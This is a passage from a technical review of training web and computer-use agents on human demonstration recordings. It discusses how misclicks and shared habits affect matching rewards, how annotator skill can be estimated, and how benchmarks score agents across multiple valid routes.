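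Several teams make this distinction when they prepare training data. *ANCHOR* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to generate desktop recordings, and excludes misclicks, unnecessary waits and brief detours from training but keeps the later steps that correct them. *OpenCUA* goes further with its human recordings by having a model write out the reasoning for each step. After a mistake, this reasoning identifies the mistake and explains the correction, so the agent also learns why the person went back.

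Step 3 is the least obvious case. The home page appears twice in the recording with two different labels. An agent that saw only the screen would have to divide its probability between "Sale" and the search box. An agent that also sees the history can match both labels by clicking "Sale" when the history is empty and searching after it comes back. The recording therefore teaches the detour as a routine. In live use, every task begins with an empty history, which is the situation with the bad label.

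Learning to search at step 1 doesn't change the rest of the training data either. Even if the agent searches every time, the next training example still shows it the page of shoes and a history in which it clicked "Sale". It gets little practice in searching first unless other recordings provide it.

A mistake in the history can mislead an agent even when the label is sound. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) describes an agent that had to install an extension from a file. After an early error, it looked for the install option in the wrong menu and eventually gave up its original plan. Training on steps like 2 and 3 could help, because they show the agent a sensible action after a failed attempt.

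Repetition is a particularly damaging kind of wasted step. When a page loads slowly, the person or agent making the recording may click the same button three times. According to the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report*, using the repeated clicks as labels teaches an agent to keep repeating when it is stuck, which causes loops in live use. The Xiaomi team stops using the repeated clicks as labels but leaves them in the history. A later step that breaks out of the loop, by going back or trying another route, remains a label. The explanation is convincing, but the report gives no figures for how often agents loop with and without this treatment.

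### Experiments that leave wrong steps in the demonstrations

No published experiment appears to have added human-like detours to web recordings, trained an agent on them with a reward for matching the recorded steps, and measured its success, path length and repeated errors. The closest experiments differ from this in at least one important way.

He, Chawla and colleagues (2025), in *WebSTAR*, come closest to testing this on the web. They collected 13,338 successful runs by an OpenAI computer-use model and had another model grade every step from 0 to 10. Fewer than half of the steps passed, even though every run had reached its goal. They then fine-tuned one agent on all the steps and another only on those that passed, leaving the rejected steps in the history. On WebVoyager, a test on live websites, the agent trained on all 97,000 steps completed 29.9% of tasks, while the agent trained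 on the 46,000 passing steps completed 39.6% and did better on all ten sites.

So wrong and wasteful steps can do real harm, even in successful runs. The effect is probably not the same size for human recordings under a matching reward. More than half of the steps in *WebSTAR* were bad, compared with perhaps 11% to 20% in AndroidControl. They also came from an agent, and the training was supervised, so the student could learn flaws it would never have sampled. The grader marked steps down whenever it found a strictly better action, so some of the rejected steps were merely inefficient. *WebSTAR* compares success rates and doesn't report whether the first agent took longer paths.

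Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found the opposite effect in a more artificial setting. They trained models from scratch on computer-generated math problems. Before each solution step, they inserted, with a set probability, a wrong step followed by a marker meaning "go back", much like opening "Sale" and returning. When the probability was one half, accuracy on the hardest problems in one set rose from 78% to 94%, even though the models saw fewer problems for the same amount of text. Excluding the wrong steps from training made little difference.

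With wrong steps inserted at a rate of 20%, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, and their correct solutions contained almost no unnecessary operations. At a rate of 50%, they went back two to four times per problem, and excluding the wrong steps reduced this. This is the only experiment described here that measures anything like path length.

A plausible explanation for the contrast with *WebSTAR* is that the errors were distributed differently. Ye and colleagues drew each wrong step at random. If a point in a solution allows two correct steps and eight wrong ones, and half of the recorded steps are wrong, each correct step appears 25% of the time and each wrong one about 6%. A model that picks the most common step will still be right. Human detours are less evenly spread. If half of all shoppers open "Sale" first and the other half split between searching and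 using the menu, a model that picks the most common first step will wrongly open "Sale".

Their errors also came with an immediate, unmistakable correction, which a browser recording often lacks. The benefit depended on when the errors appeared in training. When Ye and colleagues took a model trained on error-free solutions and adjusted a small number of its parameters on the same error-and-correction data, accuracy didn't improve significantly. Retraining all the parameters worked, but took as much computation as the original training. Developers of computer-use agents usually start from an existing model, so they can't count on the full benefit.

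Experiments with robots and other agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings support keeping recovery steps. In *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026), removing recovery data from training lowered the agent's recovery rate from 65.47 to 39.12. *EgoRecovery* (2026) trains robots on recordings of people correcting failures. Its robots recovered in 71.2% of cases when these recordings were simply mixed into the training data, and in 85.0% when training treated corrective movements separately from ordinary ones. Without the marker that separates the two kinds of movement, the rate was 55.0%.

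*Replan for Error Recovery* also varied the reward, which is closer to the problem of a flawed reference action. Misleading feedback on incorrect actions did more harm than removing feedback on individual actions. If this holds for web agents, a developer who can't tell whether "click Sale" was a useful step would do better to give no reward for that step than to reward the agent for matching it.

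## What does the reward favour when people do the same task differently?

The jacket recording came from one person. Suppose that ten annotators now record the same task, all starting from the same home page:

- Five open the main menu, click through "Clothing", "Men" and "Jackets", tick "Black" and "Under $50", and open a jacket. That takes seven actions.
- Three type "black jacket" into the search box, tick "Under $50" and open a jacket, which takes three.
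- Two misclick, one on "Gift cards" and the other on "Store finder", and have to go back before they can start properly.

All ten finish, so all ten recordings count as successful demonstrations. The home page now has four different reference actions, and a matching reward doesn't treat them equally.

### Why the most common action wins

Let q(a) be the share of annotators who took action a on this screen: 0.5 for the menu, 0.3 for the search and 0.1 for each misclick. Let π(a) be the probability that the agent takes action a. If training draws one of the ten recordings at random and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the agent earns on average

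> expected reward = Σ π(a) × q(a)

where the sum runs over all actions. This is an average of the q values, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The agent reaches that maximum only by taking the most common action every time (or by splitting its choices among actions tied for first place). Always opening the menu earns 0.5 and always searching earns 0.3. Imitating the ten annotators in proportion earns 0.36. The small reward for format in Yang and colleagues' formula changes these numbers but not their order.

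Supervised fine-tuning has a different target. It maximises the average log-probability of the recorded actions,

> Σ q(a) × log π(a)

which is highest when π equals q. The logarithm falls without limit as the probability of a recorded action approaches zero, so the agent has to keep some probability on everything in the data. Fully trained, it would open the menu half the time, search 30% of the time and misclick 20% of the time.

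Where training includes the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the quantity to maximise is

> Σ π(a) × q(a) − β × Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / π₀(a))

where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The best policy is

> π(a) = π₀(a) × exp(q(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each action's starting probability by a factor that grows with its popularity among annotators. The table shows the result for β = 0.1 and two starting models. One already copies the annotators, as it might after fine-tuning on the same recordings. The other searches 70% of the time, opens the menu 20% of the time and makes each misclick 5% of the time.

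| Action on the home page | Supervised fine-tuning | Matching reward, no penalty | With penalty, starting from a copy of the annotators | With penalty, starting from a model that prefers to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the menu | 50% | 100% | 92% | 67% |
| Search | 30% | 0% | 7% | 32% |
| Each misclick | 10% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

In the last column, training switches the agent's preference from the short route to the long one. Searching would remain the preferred route only if β were above about 0.16.

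Group-relative training doesn't maximise these sums exactly, because it divides each advantage by the spread within its group. When only two actions are possible, training still favours the more common one. When several are almost equally common, training with large groups can leave the agent with a mixture of them. In the ten-annotator case, training that starts from a copy of the annotators favours the menu. The average push in large groups is +0.12 for the menu, −0.03 for the search and −0.04 for each misclick.

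### A shared habit becomes the target

A matching reward filters out the two misclicks because they are rare and land in different places. This is an improvement on supervised fine-tuning, which retains them. But the matching reward also filters out the search for the same reason, since the formula has no term for whether an action helps.

Opening the menu is a wasteful habit, but it advances the task, so it isn't a flawed step by the definition used here. The arithmetic would be the same if those five people had clicked "Sale" instead.

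Such shared habits are likely wherever most people don't know the quick way to do a task. According to *OpenCUA*, annotators may not know the most effective way, such as a keyboard shortcut. One of its test tasks is to reopen the last closed browser tab. The agent sometimes pressed Ctrl+Shift+T, which takes one step, and sometimes used the history menu, which takes many. If most annotators use the history menu, a reward for matching their actions trains the agent not to use the shortcut.

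An agent that always takes the most common action can also get stuck where no annotator did. Suppose seven of ten shoppers open "Sale" from the home page and go back, and then five of the ten use the menu and the other five use the search box. Of the 17 actions recorded on the home page, the most common is opening "Sale", with seven clicks. An agent that sees only the current screen would open "Sale" and go back indefinitely. It needs the history of its earlier actions to break the loop.

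Rewards based on closeness have a different optimum. *HiconAgent* uses a click reward of 1 − d, where d is the distance to the recorded click. Under this reward, the best place to click is the point with the smallest average distance to all the recorded clicks. If at least half of those clicks are on one button, the best point is on that button. If they are split evenly among three buttons, it can be an empty spot between them.

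### When a crowd beats its members

Taking the most common action is a form of voting, which can produce better choices than any individual voter makes. The best-known example in models trained on human behaviour comes from chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. They then varied the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output. At a temperature of 1, the model samples moves in the proportions it has learned, and near 0 it almost always plays the most probable move.

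"Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Experts That Train Them" proves that a model that reproduces the average of its experts can't outperform the best of them. At low temperature it can, because choosing the most probable move works like a majority vote. The models trained on games by chess players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached ratings of about 1,500 at a temperature of 0.001. A matching reward should also favour the majority's actions, but it does so during training, so raising the temperature later won't bring back the minority's actions.

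The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak player's moves resemble those of a 1,500-rated player with random mistakes added, whereas a 1,500-rated player isn't a noisy version of a 2,000-rated one. This explanation fits their data, in which the recorded moves in common positions became less varied as the rating limit rose. Even where voting helped, the move that won the vote was usually not the best available. The 1,000-rated model's moves matched the first choice of Stockfish, a strong chess program, 29.6% of the time at low temperature and 22.6% at a temperature of 1.

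A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), simulated experts who each knew only part of a large set of invented facts and were wrong about the rest. When each of 100 experts was right about 20% of the facts, a model trained on their statements still answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This result depends on the errors being scattered, and the simulation drew each one independently from many possible wrong answers. A home page has far fewer plausible places to click, so people's errors will coincide more often. Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote isn't always reliable.

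They also describe how a model can beat its sources if people contribute more on subjects they know well. *OpenCUA* may benefit from this because it let annotators choose their own tasks from a list of applications. Someone who uses a spreadsheet every day is more likely to pick a spreadsheet task and to know its shortcuts. Choosing familiar tasks wouldn't help with habits that even regular users share.

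### With one recording per task

Few datasets have ten recordings of the same task. *WONDERBREAD* (Wornow, Narayan and colleagues, 2024) reports one recording per task for Mind2Web and several other earlier web and desktop datasets, and an average of 23.5 for Android in the Wild.

With one recording per task, the reference action is a single draw from q, the distribution of human actions on that screen. On the shop's home page, there is a 50% chance that it is the menu, a 30% chance that it is the search and a 20% chance that it is a misclick. The agent gets no information about which of these it is. The model can average over these differences only by learning from different tasks with similar screens.

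The chess models also had to generalise from similar positions, because most positions between about move 16 and the endgame occur only once in the data, with a single recorded move. That data covered about a billion games, while Mind2Web has only about 17 recordings per website, each for a different task.

Combining even a few recordings helps against scattered errors. If the model in effect combines three recordings from similar screens, at least two agree on the menu 50% of the time, on the search 22% and on the same misclick 6%. All three differ in the remaining 23%. The chance that a misclick becomes the target therefore falls from 20% to 6%, and the menu's lead over the search grows.

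That calculation assumes the recordings are independent, but recordings made by the same person are not. *OpenCUA* lists accepted uploads by source, before final verification. One annotation company supplied 1,975 from 14 people, about 141 each. The crowdsourcing platform Prolific supplied 1,218 from 294 people, about four each. On average, an annotator at the company therefore contributed about 34 times as many uploads as one on Prolific, so one person's habit can look like common practice in the applications they recorded most.

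### Four ways to combine recordings

A developer who has several recordings of a task can choose how to turn them into a reward. The simplest rule credits only the most common action. Another rule, the union, credits every action that any annotator took. A stricter union credits only actions that at least two annotators took. The fourth option merges the recordings into a graph whose nodes are screens and whose connections are recorded actions, and lets the agent follow any connection. The table applies all four to the home page.

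| Action on the home page | Most common action | Union | Union, at least two annotators | Merged graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the menu (5 annotators) | Credit | Credit | Credit | Allowed; 7 actions to finish |
| Search (3) | No credit | Credit | Credit | Allowed; 3 actions to finish |
| Click "Gift cards" (1) | No credit | Credit | No credit | Allowed; 5 actions to finish |
| Click "Store finder" (1) | No credit | Credit | No credit | Allowed; 5 actions to finish |
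| Click a "Jackets" banner (0) | No credit | No credit | No credit | Not allowed |

The stricter union does best here. It credits both working routes and neither misclick. Both actions earn the same reward, so the union favours neither and no longer pushes agents towards the menu if they tend to search. But it would have credited the misclicks if both had landed on the link next to the menu button, where slips tend to go.

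Its success also depends on the number of recordings. The next table shows what would happen with new groups of annotators if the shares above were each action's true popularity.

| Number of recordings | Union credits at least one misclick | Two-annotator rule credits the search | Two-annotator rule credits "Gift cards" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 47% | 8% |
| 10 | 89% | 85% | 26% |
| 20 | 99% | 99% | 61% |

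More recordings make the plain union worse, because each new annotator can add an error and nothing removes one. The two-annotator rule misses the search more than half the time with five recordings, and with twenty it lets in most of the errors it was meant to exclude. Requiring a minimum share, such as 20% of annotators, would stop the rule from becoming more lenient as recordings are added, but it would also exclude an excellent shortcut that only one person in ten knows. Giving more weight to skilled annotators could keep that shortcut, if someone can estimate their skill.

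The merged graph records where each action leads, which the other rules discard. The misclick on "Gift cards" adds only two actions, since the agent can go back and then search. That route takes five actions in total, so by length alone it beats the menu route, which takes seven. A developer could instead credit only actions that shorten the remaining path. From the home page the shortest path has three actions. After a search two remain, after a misclick four, and after opening the menu six, so only the search would earn credit. Of the rules considered here, only this one favours the efficient minority, but it treats opening the menu as a step backwards even though the menu route works.

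Merging pages that look identical can create routes in the graph that don't work. For example, two home pages can look the same even though one shopper already has an item in the basket.

### Benchmarks that accept several routes

Several benchmarks already use rules of this kind, but to score agents rather than train them. AgentNetBench, the offline test in *OpenCUA*, has 100 tasks from the project's human recordings. Reviewers removed redundant actions and added other acceptable actions at each step by hand.

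This differs from a union of recordings because the alternatives come from a reviewer's judgement. The reviewer can accept the "Jackets" banner, which none of the ten annotators clicked, and reject both misclicks. It is unclear how many alternatives the reviewers added, because the published totals don't agree. The 100 tasks average 17.63 steps, which makes 1,763 steps, but the same table gives 2,143 actions in total and a breakdown by type that adds up to 1,271.

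Accepting several actions per step doesn't fully solve the problem of different routes, because the test still shows the agent the next recorded screen, whatever it just did. If the recording followed the menu route, an agent that searches gets credit for searching, but the next screen it sees is partway through the menu.

A graph lets the agent continue along the route it chose. *ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such graphs for 119 phone tasks that older adults in China described in interviews. Annotators carried out the tasks on real phones, producing several valid recordings of each. The researchers compared the app, characteristic text and components to decide whether two screens were the same. The agent has to follow recorded actions to the end of the graph and then declare that it has finished. Its clicks may be up to 50 pixels off.

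The best agent completed 31.1% of these offline tasks, whereas the best result on the benchmark's 130 live tasks was 76.2%. Zhan and colleagues give two possible reasons. Each offline action must match a connection in the graph, while a live agent can recover by a route that nobody recorded. The two sets also contain different tasks and apps, so the gap doesn't measure how many good actions the graphs leave out.

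*SMAN-BENCH* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scores the same tasks in two ways. In single-path scoring, an agent succeeds only if every action matches one reference route. In multi-path scoring, it moves freely through a graph of stored screens and succeeds if it reaches a suitable final page within a step limit. The graph comes from automated exploration of 49 phone apps, so no annotator's habits shaped it.

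Multi-path scoring also gives partial credit at key screens, each tied to a detail in the instruction. For a request to buy a particular laptop, these are the screens where the agent selects the model, memory and colour. In the jacket task, the menu and search routes would earn equal credit once each had narrowed the results to black jackets under $50, and a detour through "Gift cards" would add no credit. A separate measure compares the number of steps taken with the minimum.

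When more routes counted, GPT-4o's success rate on simple tasks in the MobileAgent-v2 framework rose from 13.5% to 25.5%, but Qwen-VL-Max's in another framework unexpectedly fell from 20.5% to 12.6%. Xu and colleagues explain that single-path scoring supplies a correct history at every step, while an agent in the graph has to continue from its own earlier mistakes. The change in scoring therefore affects both which routes count and what history the agent works from, so the difference in success rates understates how often a single reference route rejects good actions.

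### How much annotators differ

The shares in the ten-annotator example are invented. Measuring real ones would require many people to record the same web tasks. The dataset that Wornow and colleagues collected comes closest. Thirteen Stanford students made 2,928 recordings of 598 tasks on copies of four kinds of website, including an online shop and its administration pages. Each task has at least four recordings by different people, and 4.9 on average.

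Annotators had to rehearse each task, take the most direct route and avoid wasted clicks, and they started again if they made a mistake. The team then spent two months on quality checks, which included resolving major disagreements between annotators. The recordings therefore show how much practised people differ when they are all trying to be efficient, and they presumably differ much less than they would on a first attempt.

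Some differences remained even so, because the team wrote questions about pairs of recordings in which one was more efficient than the other. Two annotators' written guides for finding the best-selling brand in the first quarter of 2022 show what a difference can look like. Both opened the same report, entered the same dates in the same order and clicked "Show Report". One then read the answer from the table, while the other scrolled to the bottom, keeping track of how many items each brand had sold.

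The table lists products rather than brands, so a careful person has to add up the quantities for each brand. The longer recording may therefore be the better one, though a checker looking for wasted steps might well reject the scrolling. If most annotators stopped at the first row, their recordings would teach the agent to skip the check.

For 162 of the tasks, annotators also watched the recordings and ranked them from best to worst. Each person ranked the recordings for about 15 tasks, which suggests that most tasks had only one judge, so the rankings don't show whether people agree on what makes a recording good. Three language models from 2023 and 2024, given only the written guides, produced rankings that barely correlated with the human ones, with averages between 0.03 and 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The models may have been poor judges, or the recordings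 may have been so similar after rehearsal and checking that the human order was partly arbitrary.

The most important figure for a matching reward is how often two annotators who reach the same screen in the same task take the same action. Nobody seems to have published it, but these recordings contain much of the data needed to calculate it, at least for experts who rehearsed.

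## Can the better annotators be identified from the recordings alone?

Giving skilled annotators more weight could let the three shoppers who search outvote the five who open the menu. Datasets rarely include skill ratings, but robot-learning researchers have built methods that estimate skill from the recordings and a list of who made each one.

### ILEED: one policy, different levels of skill

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that everyone is attempting the same best policy and that people differ in how often they depart from it. Their method, ILEED, has two equations:

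> skill of annotator i on screen s: ρᵢ(s) = σ(f(s) · wᵢ)
>
> probability that i takes action a: ρᵢ(s) × π(a|s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / N

f(s) is a list of numbers for the abilities the screen requires, wᵢ is a matching list of how much of each ability the annotator has, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. π is the best policy and N is the number of available actions. An annotator with a skill of 1 follows the best policy, and one with a skill of 0 picks actions at random. Training searches for the policy, screen numbers and annotator numbers that together make the recorded actions most probable. Setting every skill to 1 reduces the method to supervised fine-tuning.

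The equations imply a weight for each step label. In supervised fine-tuning, every recorded action pulls on the policy with a weight of 1. In ILEED the weight is

> ρπ / (ρπ + (1 − ρ)/N)

which is the estimated probability that the action came from the best policy and not from random error.

Suppose annotators A and B have each recorded many shopping tasks. On the results page, both tick the right filter every time, so both have a skill of 1 there and their labels keep full weight. The home page offers ten possible actions. A searches 90% of the time and B 40%, and each spreads the remaining clicks evenly over the other nine actions. If searching is the best policy, their home-page skills are 0.89 for A and 0.33 for B. The table gives the home-page weights early in training, when the policy is still the average of the two annotators' behavior and searches 65% of the time.

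| Recorded action on the home page | Supervised fine-tuning | ILEED, if A recorded it | ILEED, if B recorded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Any one of the other nine | 1 | 0.76 | 0.16 |

As training shifts the policy towards searching, the weights of the other clicks fall to zero. The final policy always searches, whereas supervised fine-tuning would leave it searching 65% of the time.

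These recordings are equally consistent with A being perfectly skilled and the best policy itself clicking elsewhere 10% of the time. Beliaev and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, only the true policy fits best. One condition is that the numbers describing each screen are known in advance, but in practice the method has to learn them.

A matching reward would also have favored searching in this example, because both people search more often than anything else. Skill estimates would be more useful when the better annotator's choice is not the most common one, but ILEED has difficulty in that case. Suppose B always opens "Sale" and A always searches. If searching is correct and B clicks at random, the probability of one click from each person is 1 × 1/10, or 0.1. If both are fully skilled and the policy chooses "Sale" half the time, the probability is 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.25. The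 second explanation fits better, so ILEED learns the same policy as supervised fine-tuning. With four people who always open "Sale" and one who always searches, the best fit gives the searcher a home-page skill of zero.

### What ILEED achieved

Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED outperformed the other methods in 21 of 23 settings. The 23 appear to be 16 in small grid-world puzzles (MiniGrid) and seven with a simulated robot arm. If so, the printed scores show 13 clear wins, eight ties and two losses.

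The robot recordings came from six people, two each of better, middling and worse ability, who had to put a square nut on a rod. Over the seven combinations of these groups, ILEED's success rate averaged 66.4%, against 61.6% for the best competing method, a standard imitation method with memory. But both methods reached 78.0% with all six people's recordings, the setting with the widest range of skill, where one would hope for the largest gain from ILEED.

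Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED's skill estimates on chess players, whom they sorted into five groups by rating, treating each group as one demonstrator. Using king-and-pawn endgames from a database of about ten million games, ILEED estimated the groups' skills at 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329, which matches the order of their ratings. But each group was a fifth of the player pool, with far more data than any web annotator supplies, and the top two estimates differ by only 0.0001.

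Only one experiment let skill vary by situation, because doing so hadn't improved results in the others. It chained three grid-world puzzles and used three simulated demonstrators, each an expert in one puzzle and almost random in the other two. ILEED scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. Without information about who made each recording, it scored 0.10. So knowing who made each recording can help a great deal, at least when the mistakes are random, as the method assumes.

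### *Imitating the Imperfect*: good and poor behaviour

People's mistakes are seldom random. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, therefore describe each demonstrator's recordings as a mixture of two unknown behaviours, one good and one poor:

> frequency of step (s, a) in i's recordings = αᵢ × good(s, a) + (1 − αᵢ) × poor(s, a)

All demonstrators share the same two behaviours and differ only in how often they use each. The general skill αᵢ is the share of steps that demonstrator i draws from the good behaviour. A separate score, f(s, a), is the probability that a particular step came from the good behaviour.

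Their method, LEOS-IL, learns the score by training a model to guess who recorded each step. Suppose A has a general skill of 0.9 and B of 0.4, and each supplies the same number of steps. A step that occurs only in good behaviour comes from A with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 69%, and one that occurs only in poor behaviour with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6), or 14%. Given the skills, the method can convert these probabilities into scores. A and B tick the price filter equally often, so that step has a probability of 50% and a score of 0.5, which means easy screens carry no information about quality.

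Because the skills are unknown too, the procedure alternates between the two:

1. Give each demonstrator a random skill between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Train the score so that the guesses about who recorded each step are as accurate as possible.
3. Count every step that scores above 0.5 as good, and set each demonstrator's skill to their share of good steps. Repeat steps 2 and 3.
4. If the estimated skills come out almost identical, start again with new random values.
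5. Ask an expert about five steps. If most of the labels are the wrong way round, swap good and poor throughout.
6. Train an agent in a simulator with −log(1 − f) as its reward, while continuing to refine the score.

The expert is needed because the recordings can be fitted equally well with the labels "good" and "poor" swapped. In Pan and colleagues' tests, asking the expert one question worked about as well as asking five.

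The tests used simulated robots that learn to walk, run or swim, and no people took part. Each of six demonstrators supplied 5,000 steps, drawn partly from a fully trained policy and partly from an early version of it. Their skills ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the other. The table gives the average reward, and "best rival" means the best of five other methods that received no quality labels.

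| Robot | LEOS-IL, wide range of skill | Best rival, wide range | LEOS-IL, low skill | Best rival, low skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,085 | 1,744 | 5,932 | 1,473 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,751 | 4,336 | 7,335 | 3,976 |
| Swimmer | 305 | 116 | 195 | 49 |
| Walker2d | 3,959 | 1,187 | 2,962 | 1,140 |

On three of the four robots in the wide-range test, LEOS-IL beat even an agent trained only on the good steps. ILEED did poorly, scoring 1,428 on Ant, partly because its training became unstable near the end. On Swimmer, its best saved version scored 345, more than LEOS-IL, but its last five saved versions averaged 17. Someone without access to the true reward couldn't have known which version to keep.

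When the demonstrators varied widely in skill, the method's skill estimates were off by less than 0.004 on average. When all the demonstrators were poor, the method ranked them correctly but overrated them. On Ant, it estimated their skills at 0.15 to 0.25, and only 52% of the steps it labelled good were good. Refining the score while the agent practised raised this share to 98%.

Pan and colleagues set the share of steps that the method keeps as examples of good behaviour to the true share, which a web developer may not know. On Ant in the low-skill test, where the true share was 10%, keeping 15% cut the reward from 5,932 to 3,663, and keeping 20% cut it to 1,757. Keeping 5% did almost no harm, so guessing low is safer when the true share is unknown. The final stage also needs an agent that acts in a live environment, which step-by-step matching on recordings is meant to avoid. A developer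 could instead use the scores from the earlier stages as label weights, but those scores were unreliable when skill was low.

The two behaviours were also easy to tell apart, because a trained robot and a beginner rarely make the same movement. But good and poor web annotators make most of the same clicks, which would all score about 0.5.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle the question

Someone who opens "Sale" while looking for a jacket may be searching badly, or may be efficiently checking whether any jackets are discounted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this ambiguity is general. They describe a person as a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes every bias and mistake. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because the planner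 could ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. More recordings wouldn't help, since the argument already assumes complete knowledge of how the person behaves in every situation.

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, and Armstrong and Mindermann show why that fails here. The simplest explanations include that the person wants nothing and just acts this way, and that the person wants exactly the actions taken and chooses them perfectly. The second explanation gives a matching reward, which is 1 for the recorded action and 0 for any other. Preferring simplicity also doesn't help distinguish a person's goal from its opposite. A shopper who wants a jacket and is fairly competent behaves just like one who wants to avoid jackets and is equally bad at avoiding them, and describing the second shopper takes hardly any more information. Their arguments that the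 sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones are only informal, but the problem with opposites doesn't depend on them.

They conclude that any method has to add what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. In web recordings, the written task provides a useful one. An instruction to find a black jacket under $50 rules out the possibility that the shopper wants to avoid jackets, but it doesn't settle whether looking at the sale was a reasonable part of the search.

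ILEED also assumes that demonstrators' errors are random. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) relaxes this assumption in a successor, IRLEED, which models each person as pursuing a common reward plus a personal bias, with some randomness in their choices. In a simulated moon landing where demonstrators had consistent biases but chose without randomness, ILEED's agent earned 85% of the best demonstrator's score and IRLEED's earned 114%. Where demonstrators were random but unbiased, the figures were 106% and 118%. IRLEED penalises large personal biases, because otherwise it could attribute all behaviour to bias and learn no common reward. The same penalty favours treating a habit that everyone shares as part of the common reward.

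| Method | Main added assumptions | What happens to a habit that most annotators share |
|---|---|---|
| ILEED | One best policy, with random errors around it | It becomes the policy's main action |
| IRLEED | One common reward, with small personal biases | It passes largely into the common reward |
| LEOS-IL | One good and one poor behaviour, mixed in different proportions, and an expert who checks a few steps | It can count as good or poor, depending on the expert's answers; if everyone has it equally, the method can't detect it |

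Of the three, only LEOS-IL could identify skilled annotators when they are the minority, because it uses an expert's answers rather than the number of people to determine which behaviour counts as good. But the swap applies to every screen at once, so if A is better on the home page and B is better at the checkout, neither setting is right for both screens.

### Few shared tasks

Work on crowdsourced labels shows how much annotators' tasks must overlap. Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion for Crowd-Sourced Aggregation*, consider workers who choose between two labels and make independent errors. If a worker is right with probability p, let s = 2p − 1. For any two workers, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement equals the product of their s values. Two workers give one equation with two unknowns, so nobody can tell which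 is better. Three give three equations, which is enough:

> s_A² = (s_A s_B) × (s_A s_C) / (s_B s_C)

Suppose A agrees with B on 77% of screens and with C on 68%, while B and C agree on 62%. The products s_A s_B, s_A s_C and s_B s_C are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.24, so s_A is 0.9 and A is right 95% of the time, compared with 80% for B and 70% for C. The best vote weights each person by log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.94 for A, 1.39 for B and 0.85 for C. A therefore outvotes B and C combined, and the vote would keep a shortcut that only A uses.

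This fails when B and C share habits. If they always agree with each other and A agrees with each of them 70% of the time, the estimated accuracy is 100% for B and C and 70% for A, even if A was right in every disagreement.

For larger groups, Ma and colleagues draw a link between any two workers who share a task. Skills can be recovered only if no connected part of this network can be divided into two groups with links only between them. They also have to assume that the workers are right more often than wrong overall. An earlier related paper, *Crowdsourcing with Sparsely Interacting Workers* (2017), states that skills can't be estimated if only one worker labels each task. Mind2Web has this problem because it has only one recording per task.

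ILEED can partly avoid this problem by comparing people on similar screens from different tasks. But if one person records only on a confusing airline website and another only on a simple shop, the method may rate the first person as less skilled just because the airline website is harder to use. *UI-Vision* (2025), a desktop benchmark, used a team of 70 for 83 applications. If such a team divides its work by application, its members will rarely record the same screens.

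Many annotators also contribute too little to be rated reliably. The average Prolific annotator made four uploads to *OpenCUA*, or roughly 74 steps in total. If 10% of an annotator's steps are flawed in the long run, the rate in a sample that small could easily fall anywhere from 3% to 17%, even if a reviewer could spot every flaw. For the annotation company's staff, who uploaded far more, the range would be about 9% to 11%. None of these methods would work on AndroidControl's public data, because its listed fields don't identify the annotator.

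No one seems to have published an attempt to estimate annotators' skill in this way from web or computer-use recordings, though companies may do it internally. Projects tend to treat their annotators as equals. *OmniGUI* (2026), a phone benchmark, takes its 709 human demonstrations as optimal. *Beyond Binary* (2026) has three trained annotators judge each candidate action and gives them equal votes, with a senior annotator to settle disagreements. Other robotics methods use outside evidence of quality. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics* (Cao and Sadigh, 2021) scores each demonstration partly by the total reward it earned. On the web, success alone would help little because developers usually keep only successful recordings, but the number of steps taken might help.

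The recordings that Wornow and colleagues collected would make a good first test. At least four people recorded each task, so the network of shared tasks meets Ma and colleagues' condition, and the estimates could be checked against the human rankings for 162 tasks. The main difficulty is that rehearsal may have made the annotators' skills too similar to tell apart, and LEOS-IL was least accurate when skills were similar.

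## How are flawed steps found before they are used as labels?

Estimating annotators' skill requires having several annotators do the same tasks and recording who made each demonstration, and most web datasets lack one or both. Developers therefore check the recordings directly. They first apply simple rules to every raw event, then have models and people examine single steps. Many of these checks are designed to detect broken recordings, so a useless click can easily pass them.

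### From raw events to steps

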